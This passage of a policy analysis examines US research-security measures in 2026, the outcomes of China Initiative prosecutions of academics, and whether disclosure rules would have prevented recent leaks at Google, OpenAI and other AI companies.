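That could happen, because section 215 covers only fiscal 2026 money. As of mid-October 2026, the House had passed its 2027 defense bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The Senate committee's bill would extend the ban and write the Pentagon's research security program into law, according to its section titles on the legislative site Bill Sponsor. An amendment filed in June with the House Rules Committee (2026) would go much further, barring anyone with a federal research award from using the money to collaborate with an entity on a government restricted list, or with a person "associated with" such an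 entity.

Congress has considered several wider bans and left them out of the final laws. As McKenzie (2025), in *What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science*, reports, negotiators dropped three from the law for fiscal 2026:

- The SAFE Research Act would have denied federal grants to researchers with broadly defined affiliations with hostile foreign entities.
- A Senate provision would have stopped universities with Pentagon research money from signing contracts with countries or entities of concern from 2027.
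- A House provision would have barred lead scientists on defense projects from working with such entities for three years.

APLU and AAU, two associations of research universities, opposed the SAFE Research Act but supported extending the existing ban. Their position makes sense because a university can look up a name on a list much more easily than it can judge whether a professor has an "affiliation" with a hostile entity.

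The law for fiscal 2026 did include the BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federal contracts and grants to certain foreign biotechnology companies. According to Legal 500, the government is due to publish the first list of companies by December 18, 2026, so the act will probably begin to matter in 2027. It mainly concerns the companies that agencies pay or buy from, and less the ties of individual researchers.

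### The audits of thirty universities

On August 17, 2026, the Department of War told 30 universities to audit their ties with institutions on the Section 1286 list. It included groups connected with "rebranded Confucius Institutes," successors to the Chinese government's language and culture centers. The department also ordered the universities to assess whether sensitive research had been exposed and to adopt mitigation plans, including ending "problematic partnerships" (Department of War, 2026). Universities that did not report by August 31 could lose eligibility for future federal research funding.

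The Pentagon did not name the universities, but an official gave the names to MeriTalk for its article *Pentagon Orders Research-Security Audits at 30 Academic Institutions*. They included Harvard, MIT and Berkeley, as well as much smaller institutions such as Drake University in Iowa. The American Council on Education objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence, according to Mondaq.

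In October the Pentagon announced that all 30 universities had "fully mitigated" the ties. The audits led to more than 80 "termination-related actions", about three per university. Military Times' *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026) reports that some of these actions were "precautionary" and ended ties with entities that were not on the list.

The announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer (2026), does not break down the 80 actions by type. Some universities may have closed joint laboratories, while others may have canceled student exchange agreements unused for years. The Pentagon also did not disclose how many of the ties were off the list or whether any audit found that research had leaked. The total is therefore evidence that universities complied, but it cannot be used to judge how much safer American research became.

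The incentives favored termination. The Pentagon praised seven universities by name for going "above and beyond by quickly terminating problematic relationships", and none for examining a tie carefully and keeping it. Three lawyers had advised universities in August to classify the risks and document why they kept the safer relationships, rather than terminate ties automatically (Braverman, Schroeder and Tom, *DoD Orders 30 Universities to Audit Foreign Research Collaborations*, 2026). Critics in Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026) argued that the steady erosion of research ties harms both the US and China.

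Supporters can reply that a university loses little by ending an agreement with a Chinese military academy, and that some universities may not have known about all their departments' agreements until they had to look. This is a good argument for the audit, but a weaker one for giving universities two weeks to cut ties with entities the government had not listed or risk losing federal money.

### Who can appeal

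If the Pentagon demands a mitigation that the materials scientist thinks is unfair, her university can appeal to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose office also ordered the August audits. Universities can ask the Department of Energy to reconsider a recommendation to remove someone from a proposal. NIH's written process also covers appeals against mitigation. NSF had not created an appeals process for the TRUST pilot and expected to use its existing ones.

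Appeals usually go through the university because it, not the researcher, applies for and receives the grant. NIH officials told GAO that researchers may use NIH's appeals process on their own, but that none have. Researchers have their own rights in some circumstances, such as when an agency starts proceedings to suspend or debar them from federal awards.

This puts the researcher in a difficult position, because her university may have hundreds of other grants from the same agency. People GAO interviewed said universities may put their relationship with the agency ahead of defending an employee. She can also use her university's internal appeals process, but one person told GAO these processes often don't give researchers enough information to dispute the accusation.

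### Safeguards that nobody has tested

GAO identified five safeguards that could help the five biggest research funders comply with the CHIPS and Science Act's ban on discrimination:

- written, public procedures;
- data on the race and ethnicity of the people under review;
- more than one level of review;
- training for staff on discrimination;
- public commitments from agency leaders.

The five agencies have adopted these practices unevenly. All of them have several people or offices review each case. Only NIH has documented all of its procedures, and only NIH has usable data on race. Unlike NSF, however, it does not train its staff on discrimination in these reviews.

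None of the five agencies had tested whether its safeguards work, and GAO recommended that they all do so. NASA and NIH agreed, NSF promised to consider it, and the Pentagon did not comment. The Department of Energy refused, saying it had designed its process to prevent discrimination and its civil rights staff had reviewed it. This doesn't really answer the recommendation, because a carefully designed process can still produce unfair results.

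### Equal violation rates and unequal scrutiny

GAO did its own analysis of NIH's data on 657 allegations from 2017 to 2024. Asian researchers made up the majority of the cases. Racial differences in who was investigated remained statistically significant after GAO adjusted for citizenship and the year of the allegation. China was the country of concern in 570 of the 657 allegations, and NIH considers the high number of Asian researchers unsurprising because the Chinese government recruits them heavily.

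GAO found no significant difference by race in the proportion of cases that ended in a serious violation, or in how many people resigned or lost their jobs. It concluded that the data do not indicate discrimination in the outcomes of NIH's reviews. That conclusion is reasonable, but it covers only what happened after an allegation, not how people came under suspicion.

Suppose 1,000 Asian and 1,000 white researchers hold grants, and 50 in each group are hiding a foreign tie. Investigators look harder at the Asian researchers and open cases on 80 of them, but on only 20 of the white researchers. Half of the cases in each group reveal a violation, so the violation rate per case is identical. Yet investigators caught 40 of the 50 Asian researchers who hid a tie (80%) and only 10 of the 50 white researchers who did (20%).

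The same case numbers could also come from even-handed investigators. If 200 of the Asian researchers and 50 of the white researchers were hiding ties, then 40 and 10 violations would mean that investigators caught 20% of those hiding ties in each group. NIH's explanation implies that this version is closer to reality. Even then, an innocent Asian researcher would be nearly five times as likely to face an investigation as an innocent white one, because investigators would have opened cases on 40 of the 800 innocent Asian researchers and 10 of the 950 innocent white researchers.

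GAO's figures cannot show which version is closer to the truth, because they exclude hidden ties among researchers whom nobody reported. The outcomes also depend partly on which universities NIH chose to contact. If NIH was quicker to pursue allegations against one group, that would also have affected the violation rates.

A random check of disclosures would help here too, if NIH compared how often each group hides ties. Its data would still be limited, because researchers can choose whether to report their race and ethnicity, and NIH doesn't record national origin. The other four agencies told GAO they have no plans to collect or use such data in foreign-influence reviews. Their reasons include cost, legal concerns and the worry that scientists would fear discrimination if agencies started asking for it.

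## The China Initiative: prosecuting researchers for non-disclosure

An agency that finds a hidden foreign tie can stop a researcher's funding, but only the Justice Department can prosecute her. From November 2018 to February 2022, the department prosecuted researchers under the China Initiative. Several of the best-known cases against academics failed, mostly because prosecutors could not show that the researcher had to disclose the tie, that it mattered to the funder, or that anyone had lost money because of it.

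### From espionage to undisclosed ties

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative on November 1, 2018. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of the initiative, describes the program's official purpose as stopping Chinese espionage and theft of technology. But prosecutors mostly charged academics with other offenses, typically grant fraud, lying on tax forms and failing to disclose Chinese affiliations, in what became known as "research integrity" cases. The Wire China, citing an investigation by MIT Technology Review, reports that in the first three years the Justice Department indicted about 20 academics based in the United States and formally accused only one of them of stealing secrets.

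The case against Franklin Tao, a chemistry professor at the University of Kansas, began as an espionage inquiry and became a disclosure case. According to Judge Moritz's opinion in *United States of America v. Feng Tao* (2024), a visiting scholar who was angry with Tao over the authorship of a paper demanded $300,000 and threatened to report him to the FBI as a "tech spy" if he refused. He ignored her, so she sent in an anonymous tip and later impersonated other people to make more accusations. The FBI found no evidence of espionage, but it found that Tao might have accepted a second full-time professorship in China without telling Kansas. Prosecutors charged him with ten crimes over the alleged non-disclosure.

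*US Research Security Campaign Under Strain as Cases Falter* (Thomas, 2022) describes the Justice Department's theory that researchers who hid their work in China were deliberately exploiting their employers and funding agencies. If that was true, hiding the work was a serious offense even if the researchers leaked no secrets.

### What prosecutors had to prove

Prosecutors relied mainly on two laws. The first makes it a crime to lie to the federal government. They have to prove that the defendant willfully made a statement he knew was false, that it concerned a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction, and that it was material. A statement is material if it could have influenced a decision the agency had to make.

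If a chemist tells her dean that she spent August at the beach when she was teaching in Shanghai, the dean may fire her for lying. But she has committed this crime only if the lie concerned a federal matter and could have affected a federal decision.

The second law, on wire fraud, covers schemes to cheat someone out of money or property using electronic communication, and nearly every grant application is now sent electronically. Prosecutors also used tax law against researchers who had not reported Chinese income or bank accounts, and charged some Chinese visitors over their visa applications.

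The cases below come from the Tao ruling, from Thomas's reporting, and from his later article, *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down* (Thomas, 2022).

| Defendant | What prosecutors said was hidden | From whom | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qing Wang, Cleveland Clinic | A Chinese affiliation | NIH | Dropped, summer 2021 |
| Five Chinese nationals | Ties to the Chinese military | US visa officials | Dropped, July 2021 |
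| Anming Hu, University of Tennessee | A minor post at a Chinese university | NASA | Acquitted by a judge, September 2021 |
| Charles Lieber, Harvard | Membership in a Chinese talent program, and income from it | Federal authorities, including the tax service | Convicted by a jury, December 2021 |
| Gang Chen, MIT | Ties to Chinese entities | Department of Energy | Dropped, January 2022 |
| Simon Ang, University of Arkansas | Chinese patents that named him as an inventor | Federal investigators | Guilty plea, January 2022 |
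| Mingqing Xiao, Southern Illinois University | A tie to a Chinese university, and a Chinese bank account | NSF and the tax service | Acquitted over NSF, convicted over the account |
| Zhengdong Cheng, Texas A&M | Ties to Chinese universities | NASA | Guilty plea, September 2022 |
| Franklin Tao, University of Kansas | A professorship in China | His university and two agencies | Last conviction reversed, July 2024 |

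### Ties the researcher did not have to report

Prosecutors accused Gang Chen, a nanoengineer, of fraud and other crimes, partly because he had left Chinese activities off a 2017 grant application to the Department of Energy. They reportedly dropped the case after the department told them that Chen had no duty to disclose those activities and that knowing about them would not have changed its funding decision, which meant that the omission was not material.

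Prosecutors could have asked the department both questions before they charged Chen. He accused them of failing to obtain, consider and hand over evidence in his favor. He also argued that their theory could apply to thousands of professors who had not listed every routine contact abroad, "which was not a requirement at the time". By his account, they offered him a deal that did not require a guilty plea. He turned it down because he feared it would not clear his name and that they might use what he told them against other people. MIT supported him throughout, but his research group broke up in the year after his arrest as his postdocs moved to other labs.

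Prosecutors accused Qing Wang, a medical researcher at the Cleveland Clinic, of hiding an affiliation from NIH, but his lawyer said he had disclosed it. The clinic fired him immediately after his arrest. Prosecutors dropped the charges in the summer of 2021.

The clinic later settled a civil claim by the government. Civil claims require less proof than criminal charges, and institutions often settle to avoid the cost of a trial, so the settlement is not evidence that Wang committed a crime. It suggests that the government can sometimes recover money from an institution over disclosures when it cannot convict the scientist.

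Anming Hu's case depended more on his intent. Prosecutors argued that he had hidden a minor affiliation with a Chinese university to get around the Wolf Amendment, which limits NASA's work with China. The judge found this unconvincing and acquitted him. To prove fraud, prosecutors must show that the defendant meant to deceive. A professor who leaves out a minor post because he thinks it is irrelevant lacks that intent, even if he is careless or wrong about the rules. The University of Tennessee had meanwhile fired Hu when he could not renew his work authorization. It later promised to rehire and compensate him.

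The common disclosure forms have since removed some of the ambiguity that helped these defendants. Researchers are now less likely to break the rules by accident, and those who deliberately omit something can less easily claim they misunderstood.

### A lie that could not change a decision

Franklin Tao's non-disclosure is much harder to explain as an innocent mistake. In 2017 he applied to the Changjiang Scholar program, a prestigious scheme run by China's Ministry of Education. When Fuzhou University offered him a full-time professorship under it, he called a colleague at another university to ask whether he could go part-time at the University of Kansas. He admitted on the call that saying nothing would be "problematic if this thing were ever looked into". He then asked a colleague at Kansas the same question, but said the offer came from Germany.

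Both colleagues advised him to raise it with the university, but he didn't. He recruited students for a laboratory in Fuzhou, had a member of his Kansas team get price quotes for its equipment, and prepared applications for Chinese grants. Prosecutors had several draft contracts but no direct evidence that he and Fuzhou signed one.

The case came down to a form on which Kansas asks its professors each year about financial interests and outside commitments. The order of events turned out to be decisive:

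- In October and December 2017, Kansas sent grant proposals for Tao's research to NSF and the Department of Energy.
- By January 2018, the Chinese ministry had named him a Changjiang Scholar.
- During 2018, both agencies awarded the money.
- In September 2018, Tao left the disclosure section of the Kansas form blank and certified that it was complete.
- In December 2018, he flew to China, where he spent most of his time until his arrest in August 2019.

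The appeals court assumed for the sake of argument that the blank form was a false statement in a federal matter, and considered only whether it was material. The judges first had to identify a decision that NSF or the Department of Energy still had to make when Tao submitted the form, and the majority found none. Both agencies had already funded the proposals, and the University of Kansas never sent them another proposal for him. The form was also internal, and the university did not pass it on to agencies.

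Prosecutors also argued that NSF relied on Kansas to manage conflicts of interest, and that Tao's silence kept the university from doing so. The majority rejected this too. NSF's conflict-of-interest policy covered only financial interests above $10,000 that were connected with the funded research, and prosecutors had not shown that Tao had one. The policy did not cover conflicts of commitment, such as a second full-time job. There was no evidence at trial that the Department of Energy had any conflict policy.

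The government also pointed out that both agencies had suspended Tao's grants when his activities came to light. The majority replied that the agencies had done so shortly after his indictment, and that prosecutors cannot "manufacture materiality" by charging someone with a crime.

Judge Mary Briscoe dissented, citing an earlier case in which the court held that a false statement can be material even if the official has already reached a conclusion. The two agencies were paying for Tao's research while he was arranging another job, and she thought a reasonable jury could find that his other commitments mattered to them. The majority read the earlier case differently, because the official in that case had privately made up her mind about a veteran's claim but had not yet formally decided it when the veteran lied to her.

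Briscoe's view is closer to what most funders would want, since an agency paying for a professor's time has good reason to care whether he is about to spend it in another country. The majority's view is easier to defend as criminal law, because under Briscoe's view any lie to an employer with federal grants might become a federal crime.

Agencies can avoid the problem by using the updates or yearly certifications that they can now require. A false answer in one of these would reach the agency while it was still deciding whether to keep paying.

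### Fraud without a loss

The fraud charges against Tao failed earlier for a different reason. Prosecutors had claimed that by hiding the Fuzhou post he cheated the University of Kansas out of his salary and the two agencies out of their grants. The jury convicted him on three of these counts in 2022, but the trial judge overturned all three that September because prosecutors had not proved a scheme to deprive the university or the agencies of money or property.

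A funder that receives the experiments it paid for may have preferred to know about a researcher's second job, but it is hard to say how the secrecy harmed the funder. The government's argument had some basis, since Tao drew a Kansas salary while he spent months in China. But he had arranged to be released from spring teaching, officially to concentrate on research, and prosecutors would have had to show that he intended to take pay for work he would not do.

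The National Science Foundation gives the example of a professor whose company won grants for research already completed abroad. The fraud charge was stronger in that case because the government paid for new work and didn't get it.

Tao faced ten charges. Prosecutors dropped two before the trial, the jury acquitted him of four, the trial judge overturned three convictions, and the appeals court reversed the remaining one. Before that reversal, he had been sentenced to time served and two years of supervised release.

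### The cases that held

Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, was not of Chinese descent and was far more distinguished than most of the other defendants. A jury took less than three hours to find him guilty of lying about his enrollment in a Chinese talent program and failing to report income from it to the tax authorities. As of January 2022, his was the Justice Department's only conviction of an academic at trial. Even so, Lieber struck Thomas as cavalier about his work in China and his dealings with investigators, rather than as someone who had hidden the work to exploit American institutions.

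The guilty pleas were narrower than the original charges. Simon Ang admitted lying to federal investigators about Chinese patents that listed him as an inventor, and agreed to a one-year prison term. In return, prosecutors dropped fraud charges over undisclosed Chinese businesses and talent-program money, so those charges never went to trial. Zhengdong Cheng admitted making false statements to NASA on a grant application. He agreed to a sentence of the 13 months he had already served, a $20,000 fine and repayment of the $86,876 grant.

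Cheng's case is almost the opposite of Tao's. Cheng made his false statements to the agency itself, on an application it had not yet decided, and Congress had already made Chinese ties relevant to that decision.

In the case of Mingqing Xiao, a mathematician, the judge threw out two fraud charges. The jury acquitted him of lying to NSF about a Chinese university but convicted him of failing to report a Chinese bank account on his tax returns. Prosecutors asked for a year in prison, but the judge sentenced him to a year of probation and a $600 fine.

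The convictions mostly rested on a direct lie, either to a federal official or in answer to a clear question on a tax form. However, a guilty plea is weaker evidence than a verdict, because a defendant who has already spent a year in jail may plead guilty just to go home.

Prosecutors had accused the defendants in the five visa cases of hiding ties to the Chinese military when they applied to enter the United States. In July 2021 prosecutors dropped all five cases, saying the defendants had already spent longer in detention than their likely sentences. That explanation doesn't settle whether any of the defendants had lied.

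### What the counts mean

The best-known count of the program's cases is MIT Technology Review's database, published in December 2021. The magazine's reporters explain in The China Project's *Inside the DOJ’s China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review* that they started with the department's press releases and compared them with federal court records, which sometimes differed. They also added cases that the department had acknowledged but not listed on its website, including Chen's.

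The database contained 77 cases and about 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or been convicted by then, but many cases were still open, and some defendants were abroad, where American police could not arrest them.

For academics alone, The Wire China's figures are four convictions or guilty pleas among about 20 people indicted, or about 20%. This rate also includes unfinished cases and depends heavily on the date of the count. Tao, for example, would have counted as convicted in the spring of 2022 but would not today.

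The outcomes in the table are more informative than either percentage, although the table covers the cases that attracted the most attention, not a random sample. Four of the eight academics had a conviction or guilty plea that stood. None of these convictions or pleas was for fraud or stealing secrets, and Xiao's had nothing to do with a grant.

Trade-secret cases should be considered separately because prosecutors have to prove that someone took something. They can win such cases, as the later conviction of a former Google engineer shows. A low success rate in nondisclosure cases against professors is therefore weak evidence of how well the department can prosecute theft, and a successful theft case does not justify the charges against Chen.

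### The case for the program

Defenders of the China Initiative point to the scale of Chinese espionage. Rusch thinks the initiative was bound to fail, but his *An Elegy for the Justice Department's "China Initiative"* cites a Center for Strategic and International Studies count of at least 160 publicly reported instances of Chinese espionage directed at the United States since 2000. Tromblay (2025) argues in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* that insiders remain the most damaging route for Chinese economic espionage, and names the Thousand Talents Plan among the programs responsible.

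Ellis (2023) defends the initiative most directly in *DOJ Emboldens China by Ending Initiative*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation. He argues that the initiative had many successes, that advocacy groups and the media misrepresented it, and that ending it emboldened China. He wants the government to revive it.

Defenders can also point out that spying cases take years and that the government may be unwilling to reveal its evidence in open court. A count taken after three years would then include the quick disclosure cases but miss some slower, more serious ones. Charging a provable lie is also an old and lawful tactic when prosecutors suspect theft but cannot prove it.

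Some researchers did lie about their foreign ties. Allison Lerner, then NSF's inspector general, told Congress in 2021 that research security took up more than 60% of her 20-person office's caseload, and she gave examples of researchers who had tried to evade her investigators. NIH's reviews also found many serious violations.

These are good reasons to investigate hidden ties, but weaker reasons to prosecute so many of them, because 160 instances of espionage over two decades, including some by hackers and company employees, do not show that a professor with an undisclosed Chinese title is likely to be a spy. Tao's case also shows the danger of charging a researcher with lying as a substitute for charging him with theft. The FBI had looked for espionage and found none, yet he spent nearly five years fighting the remaining charges.

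### The 2022 review

Matthew Olsen, who led the department's National Security Division, announced the end of the initiative in late February 2022 after a months-long review. He said he had found no sign that bias had driven any of the prosecutions, but he concluded that grouping the cases under one label had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

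He kept the option of prosecuting researchers, but his division would supervise these cases more closely. Before bringing charges, it would look at the evidence of intent and materiality and at the connection to national or economic security. If prosecution wasn't warranted, the government could use civil or administrative remedies. Under this policy, Chen's case would probably have failed the materiality test before his arrest.

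Moving cases out of criminal court spares researchers the threat of prison, but it also removes the judges and juries who exposed the weak cases. Thomas reports that Randy Katz, then Berkeley's vice chancellor for research, told lawmakers in 2021 that agencies were seeking sanctions without adequate due process. Katz described a researcher he had concluded was innocent but who agreed to stop applying for grants for a while rather than displease the agency.

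### Attempts to bring it back

In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package whose accompanying report told the Justice Department to restore the initiative's policies. Tom Cole, an Oklahoma Republican, defended the provision as necessary to counter Chinese technology theft. Members of both chambers opposed it in a letter supported by 82 groups, and negotiators removed the language before final passage (Samson 2026, *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*).

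Some lawyers think the program has resumed without the name. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who now defends researchers, told a panel in June 2026 that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0" (Seth, *‘China Initiative 2.0’*, 2026). Fisher described a large increase in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China. Some of his clients had their homes searched, and others were stopped at the border. Most of the investigations had not led to charges. Samson's *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* (2026) reports a lawyer's view that enforcement has moved from criminal to civil cases.

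Fisher sees the people who need a defense lawyer, so he would likely notice an increase but can't measure it. If he is right, counting prosecutions would now miss most of the activity.

Supporters of tougher rules in Congress have also turned to tools other than prosecution. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said in his opening statement at a research security hearing that criminal prosecutions, among other evidence, prove that China steals American research. But the committee's *How to Stop China’s Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026), released on October 13, mainly urges Congress to pass the SIRA Act. That bill would restrict federally funded collaboration with entities on government lists, so officials would not need to prove a researcher's intent.

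The Tribune's *US House Committee urges passage of SIRA Act* reports that the committee also wants agencies to monitor grants more closely after awarding them and to suspend or debar researchers more often when investigators' findings support it. The committee released more than 700 pages of records from NSF's inspector general alongside its report. It argues that some of the violations in these records are too serious to count as paperwork errors because they involve undisclosed Chinese jobs and pay over several years and several grants. That may well be true of those cases, but investigators' files contain allegations that a court may never have tested.

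By November 2026 neither Congress nor the Justice Department had formally restored the China Initiative. The midterm elections probably made a revival through Congress less likely, since Democrats are due to take control and a Republican-led committee made the 2025 attempt. The Justice Department could still revive it without Congress. However, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump DOJ Chief Vows 'We Will Not Back Down'*, the head of the National Security Division, which supervises these cases, announced their resignation after the election.

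## The leaks, and whether disclosure rules would have stopped them

Prosecutors accused almost none of the professors in China Initiative cases of stealing secrets, so those cases are poor evidence on whether disclosure prevents leaks. Cases at AI companies are a better test because they involve actual or alleged theft of secrets. The questions for each case are whether an honest disclosure form would have flagged the person, whether anyone would have caught a false one, and whether either would have happened in time to prevent the leak.

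The table assumes that the company or funder used the federal forms and compared them with public information, as NSF does.

| Case | Honest form | False form | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google engineer, convicted of stealing AI secrets | Would have shown a Chinese company, from early 2023 | Probably not caught | Too late for most of the copying |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI engineer, charged with secret recording | Would have shown a post at a Saudi investment firm, which federal rules allow | Easily caught, since the firm's website listed him | Probably, but with no ground to refuse him |
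| Unauthorized access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor | No form to fill in | No form to check | No |
| Employees accused of taking files to a rival | Probably nothing to report | Nothing to catch | No |
| Scientist who leaked reviewers' names and scores | Would have shown several foreign affiliations | Investigators found them | Apparently not |

### Linwei Ding's year of copying

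On January 29, 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took more than two thousand pages about the computing systems that train and run Google's large models. The pages covered Google's custom chips, its networking cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

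Ding had exactly the kind of ties that a disclosure form asks about, but he acquired them at awkward times. The trial evidence and the earlier charges, in the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan*, give this sequence:

- In 2019, Google hired him.
- In May 2022, he began uploading confidential files to his personal cloud account.
- Around June 2022, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company.
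- By early 2023, he was founding his own AI company in China and acting as its chief executive.
- In April or May 2023, the uploads ended.
- In late 2023, he applied to a government talent plan in Shanghai.
- In December 2023, he downloaded the files to his own computer, and resigned less than two weeks later.

Based on the available evidence, a disclosure form at hiring would have shown nothing. The Google employee started copying before his first known tie, which was only a job discussion. An honest person could leave that off the federal forms because it is not yet a post or a contract. If Google had required a new form every January, the first with anything to report would have been in 2023, about eight months into the twelve months of copying.

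A truthful answer then would still have been useful, because the files stayed in his cloud account until December. Google could have examined his uploads and perhaps dealt with the files before he moved them.

But Ding kept both companies secret from Google and would presumably have left them off a disclosure form too. Checking the form against papers and patents probably wouldn't have exposed him, because a founder looking for money doesn't need to publish research. Talking to investors might have worked better, since Ding told potential backers several times that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

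The question about talent programs would have helped least. Ding applied to the Shanghai plan months after the uploads ended, so he could have truthfully certified throughout the copying that he belonged to no such program. A system that blocked or reported uploads to personal accounts could have stopped him in the first month, whether or not he had ties to a Chinese start-up.

### The recorder behind the television

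On September 30, 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. They installed a camera, which filmed Alfozan looking behind the television on October 5, according to a New York Times report that La Nación published in Spanish as *Surgen más datos sobre el empleado de OpenAI que puso el micrófono*. The FBI arrested him on October 9. Prosecutors say that he, his wife and another relative had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for October 12.

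Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) notes that the October 27 indictment charges him only with intercepting conversations, not with espionage or theft of trade secrets. When he was arrested, OpenAI said it had no indication that anyone had taken source code, model weights or customer data, according to MyJoyOnline's *Saudi man charged with planting 'sophisticated' recording device in OpenAI office*.

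Prosecutors first told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On November 23, they reported finding hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings from OpenAI in September, many of which touched on possible trade secrets. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) adds that prosecutors also found a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership, and that he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. His lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to that government.

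Judge Alex Tse nevertheless granted him release the next day on a $1 million bond. Tse saw no "spy story" in the case so far, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Prosecutors asked the court on November 25 to reverse the release decision, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported that a judge would hear the request on December 3. The trial is due to start on January 20, 2027, but the defense wants a later date.

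RAED Ventures, an investment firm in Riyadh, lists him on its website as a venture partner, alongside a Saudi prince. Hindustan Times' *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI employee caught planting a recording device* dates that post to 2023. If that date is right, and OpenAI had asked him to complete the federal forms when it hired him in July 2025, he would have had to list the post on the biographical sketch. If he had left it out, anyone who searched for his name could have noticed the omission.

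But the post would probably not have kept him out. Saudi Arabia is not one of the four countries of concern named in the CHIPS and Science Act, so the ban on malign talent programs would not have applied, and the Pentagon's matrix would probably have required no mitigation. A nationality rule like the June 2026 order would not have covered him either, because he has been a permanent resident since 2020. OpenAI may have known about RAED and seen nothing wrong with it, but it declined to discuss its vetting with The New York Times.

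His other alleged ties are harder to classify on a disclosure form. He said on a podcast that he and other Saudi technology professionals in Silicon Valley had advised Saudi organizations, including the kingdom's social insurance agency. Whether he would have to report this depends on whether he had a title or the advice related to his research. Prosecutors also say a member of the royal family repeatedly urged him on WhatsApp to return to Riyadh and join an AI initiative. According to Mint's *As AI race heats up, so does battle for talent* (2026), he agreed that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, but said he would not leave until his OpenAI stock vested. Federal forms have no place to report recruiting messages like these.

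None of this establishes why he made the recordings, if he made them. If he did and Saudi Arabia was not involved, a screen that stopped him because of RAED would have stopped the right person, but for a reason unrelated to the recordings.

### Contractors, rivals and outside researchers

In April 2026, people reportedly gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, through a contractor. A disclosure rule for people who apply for access would miss anyone who gets in without applying. Anthropic could also require disclosures from its contractors' staff, but that would help only if the person responsible had a foreign tie or conflict of interest to report.

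Secrets also move between American companies. Mint describes litigation between Apple and OpenAI over claims that employees took confidential files to their new jobs, and a similar claim by Elon Musk's xAI against an engineer who went to OpenAI. These disputes concern rival employers, not foreign governments, and an employee who is about to resign may have no second job to disclose. A conflict-of-interest question would work better for outside testers, because a testing firm with two competing AI developers as clients usually has no reason to hide either.

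Some people acquire a reason to leak only after a company has given them access. In 2022, a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about users linked to critics of the kingdom in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars. A form that asks about outside income covers such payments, but someone taking bribes is unlikely to report them.

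Prosecutors have also charged three Silicon Valley engineers with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies. The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* alleges that confidential data went to Iran. The charges have not been tested in court, and a person can steal trade secrets without having any foreign post or contract that a disclosure form would reveal.

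Universities have leaks too. In an example from the National Science Foundation, a scientist leaked reviewers' names and scores. An honestly completed disclosure form would have revealed the scientist's foreign affiliations. But colleagues noticed the behavior first, and a foreign affiliation does not by itself explain why someone would leak a reviewer's name.

None of these cases involves an outside researcher to whom an AI company had given deep access. That is weak evidence that such researchers are safe, because there have probably been very few of them. A possible exception is the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model, whose weights appeared online soon after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. Whoever posted the weights made them free to everyone, which does not require a foreign sponsor.

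The employees had opportunities that an outsider usually lacks. Ding could copy chip designs from Google's internal network, and Alfozan worked in the building where OpenAI's executives met. A university researcher who studies activations through a remote interface has neither opportunity, though she may learn how to get around a model's safeguards.

### Jacob Coxon's 90%

The known cases may be only a fraction of the real ones. Jacob Coxon worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone. In a podcast interview soon afterward, he said he was 90% sure that China already had spies inside both companies.

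Coxon said that people at the companies talked about this, sometimes as a joke. He accused no individual, said he did not want a witch hunt, and admitted he was not an expert in security procedures, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro* (2026). UDN's *Anthropic前研究員警告*, which summarizes a South China Morning Post report, notes that he also offered no evidence. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy and cybersecurity, called the claim irresponsible.

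Triolo has a point, because such suspicion falls on many people. Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA* cites a count by the think tank MacroPolo in which 38% of the top AI researchers working in the United States were from China and 37% were American. Coxon said he expected a ban on Chinese citizens but would find it sad, since some of them are his friends.

But he is not the only insider who believes spies have succeeded. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that he assumed foreign governments had already obtained some sensitive information from AI companies. He added that the most valuable secrets can be a few lines of code, according to Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies*. Amodei was asking the government for help with security at the time, and he did not prove his claim either.

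Coxon wants the companies to vet their staff more thoroughly. He told the interviewer that they do not run background checks suited to a technology that could become a superweapon. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that he also favors hiring restrictions like those in the aerospace industry. OpenAI describes its insider-risk program as rigorous.

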